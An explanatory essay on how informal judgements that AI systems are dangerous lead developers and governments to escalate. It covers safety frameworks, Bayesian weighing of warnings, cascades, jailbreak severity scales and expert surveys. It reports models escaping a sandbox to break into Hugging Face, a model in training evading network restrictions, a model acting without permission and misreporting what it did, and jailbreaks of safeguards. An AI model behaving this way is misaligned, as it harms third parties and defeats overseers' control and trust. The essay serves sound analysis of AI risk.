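# How Informal Danger Assessments of AI Systems Influence Escalation by Developers and Governments

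## What is an informal danger assessment?

An informal danger assessment is a judgement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is dangerous, made outside a fixed test procedure or going beyond what the procedure measured. People who build, test or watch AI systems often make such judgements before any official procedure has found that a system is dangerous, and sometimes after one has found that it isn't. Companies sometimes delay a product because of such a judgement, and governments sometimes forbid its sale. Any move to a stronger response is an escalation, but many warnings don't lead to one.

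Two judgements about the same system show the contrast. In early 2026 the US developer Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its Frontier Red Team, 15 employees who play the part of attackers. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* quotes the team as saying, "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different." Anthropic also measured how far the model could speed up a small program that runs on an AI chip, and published the result in the model's system card, the technical report that a developer issues on a new model. The best speedup was 399 times, above the threshold of 300 times that the company equates with about 40 hours of human work. Unlike the speedup, the team's remark has no scale or threshold to compare it with, and it is hard to think of a result that would have proved it wrong.

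### The companies and models

Most of the recent cases involve Anthropic and OpenAI, which both build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore withheld it from the public and offered it to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched two successors that shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

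During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain them. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and OpenAI described it in a safety overview as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

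### Where procedure runs into opinion

The word "Critical" comes from a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can develop working zero-day attacks of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

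To decide whether Astra qualified, OpenAI first used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In later assessments led by experts, it built complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These results are strong evidence, but they don't measure the threshold itself, because no test establishes whether the systems are "many" or which of them are critical. OpenAI judged from all the evidence that Astra met the standard.

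Others can read the same words differently. Six weeks earlier, an outside expert had argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in already met the threshold on a plain reading. Fortune also noted that the phrase "of all severity levels" was open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer the question then, and it later presented Astra as the first model it placed at that level.

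The conclusions in Anthropic's system card depend even more on opinion. The 399-fold speedup came from a set of tasks meant to show whether a model might drastically accelerate AI research. Mythos Preview, like its predecessors, did so well on nearly all of them that the scores could no longer rule out that possibility, and Anthropic did not use them in its decision. It relied mainly on the judgement of one officer, who had talked to employees and watched them work with the model, and supplemented this with a survey of 18 staff. The officer concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. On biological weapons, the result depended on how Anthropic interpreted its own threshold. Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, many models already gave "significant help" to skilled weapon-makers. It chose a narrower reading, which it thought closer to the danger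 it had in mind, and found that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold.

The same problems appear in other companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe". Most companies promised only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or that they would act "as appropriate".

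Formal and informal assessments overlap, but a developer that follows a framework has said beforehand roughly what it will look for and who will decide, and outsiders can hold it to that. The commitment can also have legal force. As Stelling and colleagues note, a California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. An engineer's hunch carries no such commitment, but it can pick up dangers that a framework leaves out. Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to search for risks that nobody had yet listed, and a danger missing from the list is likely to show up first as somebody's impression. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though, by its own account, its framework did not require it to.

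### Who gives the warning

Technical staff are closest to the evidence because they handle models months before the public does and know which safeguards are switched on. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman) describes e-mails in which two employees told top executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Staff can observe how their own company monitors its models, but they know much less about rival companies' models or what outside attackers already have. Their views also tend to reach the public without names or details. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models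 could be safely released. Readers learn that the worry is widespread, but not which model or test prompted it.

Former staff can give warnings under their own names. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). Former staff have seen the work from the inside, but they lose access when they leave, and their knowledge quickly goes out of date.

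Executives see across the whole company, including its plans and finances, but they also have something to sell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, included the line "no one fully understands the consequences of this" in the announcement that Astra had finished training, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*. Such a statement can be both candid and promotional. Writing about Mythos Preview, the software developer and commentator Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but added that the caution was probably warranted in this case. Commentators like Willison have no stake in the launch and usually no access to the model, so they judge from what the developer publishes and what other experts report.

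Outside testers get access on terms that the developer largely sets. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim trusts. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the institute stressed that the attacks were simulated. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also gave access to researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, and they saw far more than an ordinary tester would.

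The assessor in the oddest position is a company that is both the developer's partner and its competitor. In June 2026 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, showed US officials that it could jailbreak one of Anthropic's new models, meaning it could prompt the model in a way that got past its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) raises the question of why an investor would do this. A firm like Amazon has the skill to test a model thoroughly and can contact the government without the developer's permission. But it lacks the developer's own record of how the safeguards perform overall, and its motives are hard for others to judge.

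### The steps of escalation

For a developer, the least disruptive response to an alarm is to investigate and carry on. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Extra checking is slightly more disruptive. For example, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it let employees widely use an early version of Mythos Preview.

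A developer that stops work loses computing time, and loses more the longer the stop lasts. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the run ended about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added precautions. It had paused for longer after the Hugging Face break-in, stopping certain frontier training for two weeks and one large run until 28 August. Work of this sort can resume where it left off, but the developer can't recover the lost time, which a competitor may have used.

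The next steps affect customers and income. A developer can slow a launch, as OpenAI did with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that technical staff told a security conference that testing had also slowed while the company improved its security. A developer can also restrict the release to chosen users, or drop it. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model acted without permission and misreported what it had done. Some insiders quoted by Mills would go further and stop training new models entirely.

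A decision's cost does not always indicate how hard it is to reverse. A company can widen a restricted release later, but withdrawing a model after launch takes it away from people who have built work around it, and if the developer has published the model's files, no one can recall them. This favours caution before a launch. But limits on release do not address accidents inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

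Governments have fewer levels of escalation. Officials can receive a notice and do nothing, as US officials did when Anthropic told them several times about the upcoming launch of Fable 5. They can call a meeting or ask for information, which commits nobody. They can have a body such as UK AISI test the model, or ask the company to hold it back, though the company may refuse. An order needs a legal basis, binds the company at once, and stays in force until officials act again to lift it. The US government issued one on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as a directive under export-control law.

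### What "extremely dangerous" leaves open

A warning that a model is extremely dangerous might mean that harm is likely, or that it would be severe if it occurred. The warning might refer to next week or to the next decade, and it may or may not take safeguards into account. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether to call it extremely dangerous.

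Headlines described Mythos Preview as too dangerous to release, while Anthropic's overall finding was that catastrophic risks "remain low". These statements are compatible because they concern different harms. Anthropic feared that attackers would exploit software flaws faster if anyone could use the model, which is serious and fairly probable, but much less severe than the mass-casualty disasters that its framework mainly addresses. Such judgments also depend heavily on safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic judged only one of them fit for the public. Astra reached the Critical threshold, but OpenAI released it because it considered its protections sufficient.

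Labels can also imply an explanation. After the Hugging Face break-in, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". The models had been pursuing a high test score, as instructed, with tools that people had given them. Khlaaf argued that such words blur the difference between a system acting on its own account and one with a badly designed reward, the signal that defines success for a model. The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes, though Hugging Face suffered a break-in either way.

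Intelligence agencies had the same problem with wording decades ago. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) begins with an officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer says that there is a new airfield, that it is "almost certainly" military, and that the other side might possibly lengthen the runways. The first statement is a fact, the second a confident judgement and the third a guess about the future, but the officer delivers all three in the same tone. People often talk about AI in the same way. It is a fact that Astra found two unknown flaws in V8, a judgement that it could do as much to most other software, and a forecast that criminals will get hold of this ability.

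In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%, but members of the board responsible for the estimates gave figures from 20% to 80%, according to an account by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin quoted in *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018). A government would prepare very differently for an 80% chance of invasion than for a 20% chance. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (Wark) reports a later survey within the agency that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions. Kent wanted analysts to attach numbers to their words, but he did not persuade the agency.

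Readers can misinterpret probability phrases even when a published key defines them. The UN climate panel assigns a numerical range to each of its phrases, so that "very likely" means a chance above 90%. But in experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, readers tended to interpret the phrases as closer to even odds than the panel intended.

A number also doesn't help if nobody knows what it measures. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators at OpenAI, wrote that the Hugging Face hack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra had seen unusually good evidence, but there is no agreed sequence of steps leading to a takeover, so nobody can say where the halfway point is.

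Rewording can make some warnings testable. One researcher told Mills that if companies keep making models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". As it stands, no particular result would count against this. A testable version might predict the outcome of a trial, described here with figures invented for illustration. Before June 2027, a developer gives its monitors and human reviewers 200 pieces of work by its strongest model, which has hidden sabotage in half of them on the testers' instructions. The researcher puts the chance at 70% that the reviewers will miss at least 20 of the 100 sabotaged pieces, and expects them to miss fewer than five in the same trial with the previous year's best model. This prediction is narrower than the original warning, because a model that hides sabotage when told to is not the same as one that deceives people for ends of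 its own. The researcher could be wrong about the trial and still be right about the larger fear.

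## What makes a danger judgement credible?

Even a precisely worded warning can be wrong, so whoever receives it has to decide how far to believe it and whether to act. Simple arithmetic underlies both decisions. Companies and governments rarely have the figures to do the calculation, but it shows which facts about a warning matter.

The calculation starts with the prior, the probability of danger that a listener would have given before hearing the warning. It then needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

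posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of new frontier models are dangerous in some particular way, and that a tester warns about 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the tester warns about 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 16 of the 114 warnings are correct, so a warning raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 14%. Most warnings are false alarms even though the tester is eight times as likely to warn about a dangerous model as a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 8). If the tester doesn't warn about a model, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 0.5%.

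If a second tester of the same accuracy examines the model separately and also warns, the odds multiply by 8 again, and the probability of danger reaches about 57%. If the second tester only repeats the first, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 14%. Many real second opinions are somewhere in between. Suppose the second tester copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half. A second warning would then follow the first in 90% of dangerous cases and 55% of harmless ones, and would raise the probability only to about 21%. Testers who never speak to each other can also lack independence, for example if they both use the same flawed test.

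### When to act

A probability of 14% may justify some responses and not others. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. A miss is a real danger that gets no response. Acting is worthwhile if

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If missing a real danger would do 20 times as much harm as a needless round of extra testing, testing is justified once the probability of danger, p, exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A needless recall does far more harm than needless testing, so the threshold for a recall is higher. If missing the danger would do only twice as much harm as a needless recall, p has to exceed one third. In the invented example, one warning justifies more testing, and a second independent warning justifies a recall.

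The rule assumes that acting prevents the whole harm. If extra testing would catch the problem only half the time, its benefit halves and the threshold rises from about 5% to 9%. Someone who follows the rule and acts when the probability of harm is exactly 5% will be responding to a false alarm 19 times out of 20, so a false alarm doesn't prove that acting was a mistake.

The rule is least helpful when the feared harm is human extinction, because missing a real danger would be so harmful that almost any suspicion would seem to justify almost any action. In practice, people then argue about whether the probability means anything and whether the action might increase the danger, for example by giving the lead to a less careful developer.

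### How repetition passes for confirmation

If ten people call a model dangerous, they may have judged it independently, or nine may have copied the first. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how rational people can end up copying one another. In its model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless. Each person receives a private hint that is more likely right than wrong, and sees what earlier people chose but not their hints.

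The first person follows their own hint. The second follows theirs if it agrees with the first person's choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two choose alike, the third should copy them whatever the third hint says, because their choices together outweigh it. Later people therefore learn nothing about the third hint from the third choice. This leaves the fourth person, and everyone after that, in the same position as the third, which is called an informational cascade.

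By their formula, if each hint is right 70% of the time, there is about a 25% chance that everyone ends up copying the wrong choice. A crowd of thousands therefore does only slightly better than one person acting alone, who would be wrong 30% of the time. If eleven people voted on their own hints without seeing the others' votes, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

Cascades also start quickly. Even when the hints are almost worthless, the chance that a cascade has begun after ten people is more than 99.9%. But a cascade rests on very few hints, so a little new public information can reverse it. If people could see the earlier hints as well as the choices, contrary evidence would build up and eventually correct the error. A tester who publishes results therefore helps later judges more than one who publishes only a verdict. People who warn about AI usually give some reasons,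 so the model overstates the problem. Still, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the later theory and finds the same weaknesses: poor pooling of information, inaccurate decisions and fragile mass behaviour.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, added memory and reputation to this account. People tend to think an event is more likely if they can easily recall examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Each repetition of a warning makes it easier to recall and therefore more plausible, so more people repeat it. Some join in because they assume others know better, and some because they want approval. Kuran and Sunstein called this process an availability cascade and blamed it for costly scares, including the one over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. But they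 also held that these cascades often do good by drawing attention to problems the public has long neglected.

Their remedies included peer review, a public database of scientific findings on risk, and more protection for civil servants from sudden public demands. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) replied to Sunstein that attitudes to risk also express cultural values, which expert cost-benefit analysis leaves out. In the case of AI, someone may accept an estimated 5% risk but object to a private company taking that chance with other people's lives.

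Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributed the difference largely to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres in the meantime. Cascades can amplify true warnings as readily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that Coxon was right or wrong. Several Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with Coxon, which is more informative than the view count, but they work for the same company and know much of the same evidence, so their judgements are not fully independent. Dismissals can spread in the same way, when people repeat that a warning is hype without having examined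 it.

### What each kind of evidence proves

A reproducible demonstration proves that something can happen, so nobody has to take the reporter's word for it. Evidence was a sticking point in the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic said that only "verbal evidence" supported the reported jailbreak, while officials cited a "highly credible trusted partner". The government issued its order while the jailbreak's severity was unresolved. A reproducible demonstration would still have left open how often the attack worked and how much harm it could do.

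Failing to find an attack proves less than finding one. CNAS reports that by January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many different forbidden requests. In February the UK AISI developed a stronger attack method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two systems belong to different companies, so the later result doesn't contradict the earlier one. But the January result covered only the attacks the testers tried.

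A baseline comparison tests whether weaker or already available tools can do the same harmful thing. When Anthropic ran one on the Amazon report about Fable 5, every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If harmless models give the same alarming result as dangerous ones, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the result is weak evidence of danger. However, the comparison covers only the tasks that somebody thought to include, and a model that adds little to an existing danger is not necessarily safe. If developers compare each model only with the one before, abilities can also rise a long way over several models without any single increase looking large.

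Independent tests reduce the effect of a developer's interests and blind spots. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions against four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest. Developers had usually compared their safeguards with those of their own previous model, which cannot reveal such gaps between companies.

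Outsiders often can't examine the independent test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this account of its view comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government's testing framework was confidential and that neither side had to publish results. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* found that most developers exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which private researchers can report flaws. Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5 is more open because it doesn't require a secrecy agreement, but it covers only hacking.

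Independence doesn't make a danger judgement credible if the test measures the wrong thing. Anthropic argued in November that single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. An outside body using the same tests would have the same limitation.

A specific, dated claim gives other people a way to show that the claimant is wrong, though it isn't itself evidence of danger. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Unlike most warnings, this one has both a number and a date. But if the decade passes safely, Hubinger can fairly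 reply that an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. The forecast would be useful before 2036 only if it came with predictions about smaller events along the way.

Access puts a person in a position to know. It matters most when the evidence exists only inside a company, as with the behaviour of an unreleased model. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher whom Newport quotes, wrote that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. This pattern is only weak evidence that closer access reveals more danger, because it would also appear if people who already shared the founders' fears joined early and rose to senior positions.

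People can make and assess an argument based on public facts without having worked at an AI company. Newport, for example, argues that the recent trouble comes from a narrow class of systems that have hacking tools and few restrictions and run for days without supervision. Newport distinguishes these from ordinary coding agents, for which OpenAI had examined tens of millions of interactions without finding a high-severity incident. But Newport would have no way of knowing if an unreleased model had started to behave differently.

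A forecasting record would show how often a person warns when danger is real and how often when it is not, which are the numbers the arithmetic needs. Researchers commonly grade forecasters with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A meaningful score requires dozens of settled forecasts, and hardly any prominent people who warn about AI, or who doubt those warnings, have published that many.

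A good forecasting record in other fields may not carry over to AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI specialists gave a median chance of about 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on mostly political and economic questions, gave about 0.4%. But the superforecasters also gave only about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' low estimate for the Olympiad is a reason not to treat their lower extinction figure as decisive, though it was a single question about progress and doesn't prove that they are wrong about extinction.

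### Scoring a jailbreak

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic began to turn several of these kinds of evidence into a common score that companies and governments could use to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It published an outline on 30 June 2026 and said it was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A fuller draft in July set out five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below.

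A jailbreak's level depends on four scores. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, and it is lower if an expert has to sort the good outputs from the bad. Breadth is the number of targets or types of attack for which the technique works. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational. Otherwise, the total of the four scores determines a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it because the jailbreak has exposed a single very serious flaw in common software, or because no fix is likely soon.

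Anthropic illustrated the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, the finding would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same finding would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, published version 1.0 of a similar scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores four factors from 0 to 3 and combines them into a rating from low to critical. The score for capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well in an attack as one without safeguards. The Forum is taking comments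 until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum also plans to test the scale on a range of jailbreaks.

In June, CNAS proposed that government bodies do the scoring instead. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before scoring it.

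| | Anthropic (July) | Frontier Model Forum (November) | CNAS (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what it makes possible | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of uses | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Ease of use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate score |
| Ease of obtaining it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in long conversations and tasks | No separate score | No separate score | Depth |
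| Main users | Developers, partners and governments | Developers and security researchers | CAISI and the NSA |

The main weakness of the industry scales is that the companies drafting them also make the products being judged. A low score protects a company from expensive repairs and perhaps from a government order. The rule against lowering a provisional level helps a little, but someone still has to choose the four scores, and the important one depends on which existing tools count as the baseline. A developer that includes many obscure tools will find smaller gains. In June, Anthropic judged all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 to be minor, based on comparisons it had made itself. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but acknowledged very limited knowledge of the details. It also said Anthropic was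 bidding to write a rulebook for the whole industry.

The companies know best how their safeguards fail, and a scale drafted without them would probably be worse. This is a stronger reason to let them help design the scale than to let them do the scoring. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each, much as they already do for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would check the companies' safeguards. The proposal's levels would apply to AI models, whereas the jailbreak scales rate only ways around a model's safeguards. A model can be dangerous without any jailbreak, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

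### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics say that AI companies talk about danger because it makes their products sound powerful, or because it encourages rules that suit them. Suppose a company would call its model alarming in 80% of cases where it is dangerous and 60% of cases where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, so a listener who initially saw a 2% chance of danger should raise that estimate only to about 2.6%. A commercially motivated warning may still be true, but it is nearly useless as evidence, so the listener has to look for other evidence.

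In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined a broad version of the charge, in which talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, and so distracts from the harm that AI does today. They accepted that investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success produced both the investment and the fear, as it could have done. They also pointed out that many academics and others without the executives' commercial interests signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. One of the paper's writers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

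This reply deals with the movement as a whole and leaves open whether a particular company is exaggerating. Better evidence on that point is a costly signal, a warning that makes whoever gives it lose money, position or reputation. A signal is convincing if someone who faked it would lose more than they gained. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in 1973 to explain how job applicants can prove their ability to employers.

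A warning is more credible when the person giving it stands to lose more than they gain. Suppose an employee who warns the public would lose $3 million in shares and gain fame and a new job worth $1 million. Someone who thought the model harmless would lose $2 million by pretending otherwise, while someone who feared a disaster might accept that loss. It is therefore hard to dismiss Coxon, who forfeited equity, as acting for personal gain. Staff who warn anonymously risk less, but they also gain no fame.

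A company's sacrifices are harder to assess. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview, but it also gained publicity and perhaps goodwill from officials. Outsiders cannot tell whether it expected a net loss. Losing both new models for almost three weeks in June was plainly expensive, but Anthropic did not choose that loss, and a loss makes a warning more credible only if the warner could foresee it. The episode does show that alarming talk carries a commercial risk, because governments may take it seriously.

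A similar test applies to the suspicion that large companies support strict rules to protect themselves from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. A company with this motive will favour requirements it already meets and prefer to measure its own compliance. Supporting rules that would delay its own next model and let outsiders judge its compliance is better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and has promised the government earlier access to its models. But it is also helping to write the scale for judging its own failures, so its record contains evidence of both sincerity and self-interest.

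Costly signals, such as giving up a fortune, can remove the suspicion that a warning is a sales pitch, but they show only that the warner is sincere. The belief may still be mistaken, so listeners need a demonstration or a test to learn whether the fear is justified. Newport, for example, treats the Anthropic researchers' fears as sincere but doubts that agents built on language models could by themselves become superintelligent and threaten human survival. Newport thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop building the riskiest kind of agent today with almost no loss of expected revenue, and guesses that they continue because of an ideology in which superintelligent AI will either save the world or destroy it.

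### What surveys of experts add

When single warnings are hard to assess, researchers can ask many experts instead. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk anonymously and gave reasons. They then saw one another's answers and could revise their own over three rounds. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues, and participants can learn more from shared reasons than from ratings alone. Both features make a cascade, in which experts adopt one another's views without thinking, less likely.

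The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or cyber-offence. Assuming companies and governments took practical precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

In these figures, a catastrophe can mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single large hurricane can cause losses that large. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 85%. The experts' answers do not imply a figure that high, because the risks overlap heavily, but probably few experts had the combined total in mind. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not calibrated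 against real frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

The study is mainly useful for setting a prior, meaning how likely a listener thinks danger is before hearing a specific warning. Serious concern is common among the specialists who took part, so a listener who starts from a one-in-a-million chance should have a good reason for choosing such a low number. The study can't show whether a particular model that someone has warned about is dangerous, because the specialists were not judging that model.

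Experts also disagree in ways that an average doesn't show. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and expected that people could always switch off a badly behaved system. The other saw future AI as an agent that might resist control and expected it to develop drives such as self-preservation. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that people can always switch AI off averaged 1.29 among safety researchers and 2.93 among academics. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

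The least worried respondents also knew least about AI safety concepts, while the most worried knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Field suggests that explaining safety concepts better would help, but the survey can't show whether learning about them makes people worry or worry leads people to learn about them. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, mostly from a single fellowship programme.

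The two camps can hear the same warning and reasonably respond in opposite ways. Take the tester from the first example, whose warnings have a likelihood ratio of 8. After one warning, a listener who initially put the probability of danger at 0.1% would raise it to just below 1%, while one who started at 20% would raise it to 67%. With the costs used earlier, the first would not even order extra tests, while the second would recall the model. More warnings of the same quality would bring the camps' estimates closer only if the warnings were independent. A trial whose result the camps had predicted differently, such as a test of whether a model resists being switched off, would narrow the gap more.

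### A checklist for neglected warners

In their book *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former US counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy studied people who had correctly predicted disasters and been ignored, including those who warned about the flooding of New Orleans and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. They called such people Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed, and drew up a checklist for recognising them.

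The checklist has four parts. The first, on the warning, covers whether a response is available, whether such a disaster has happened before, and whether the prediction sounds too outlandish or too vast to take in. The second, on the audience, covers whether responsibility is spread so widely that nobody acts, whether officials understand the technical details, and whether the remedy conflicts with their ideology. The third covers the person giving the warning, or "Cassandra", who is typically a proven technical expert who argues from data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. Many are also anxious or hard to get on with. The fourth covers the critics, who may have money or reputations at stake, may lack expertise, or may agree with the warning but say that now is not the time to act.

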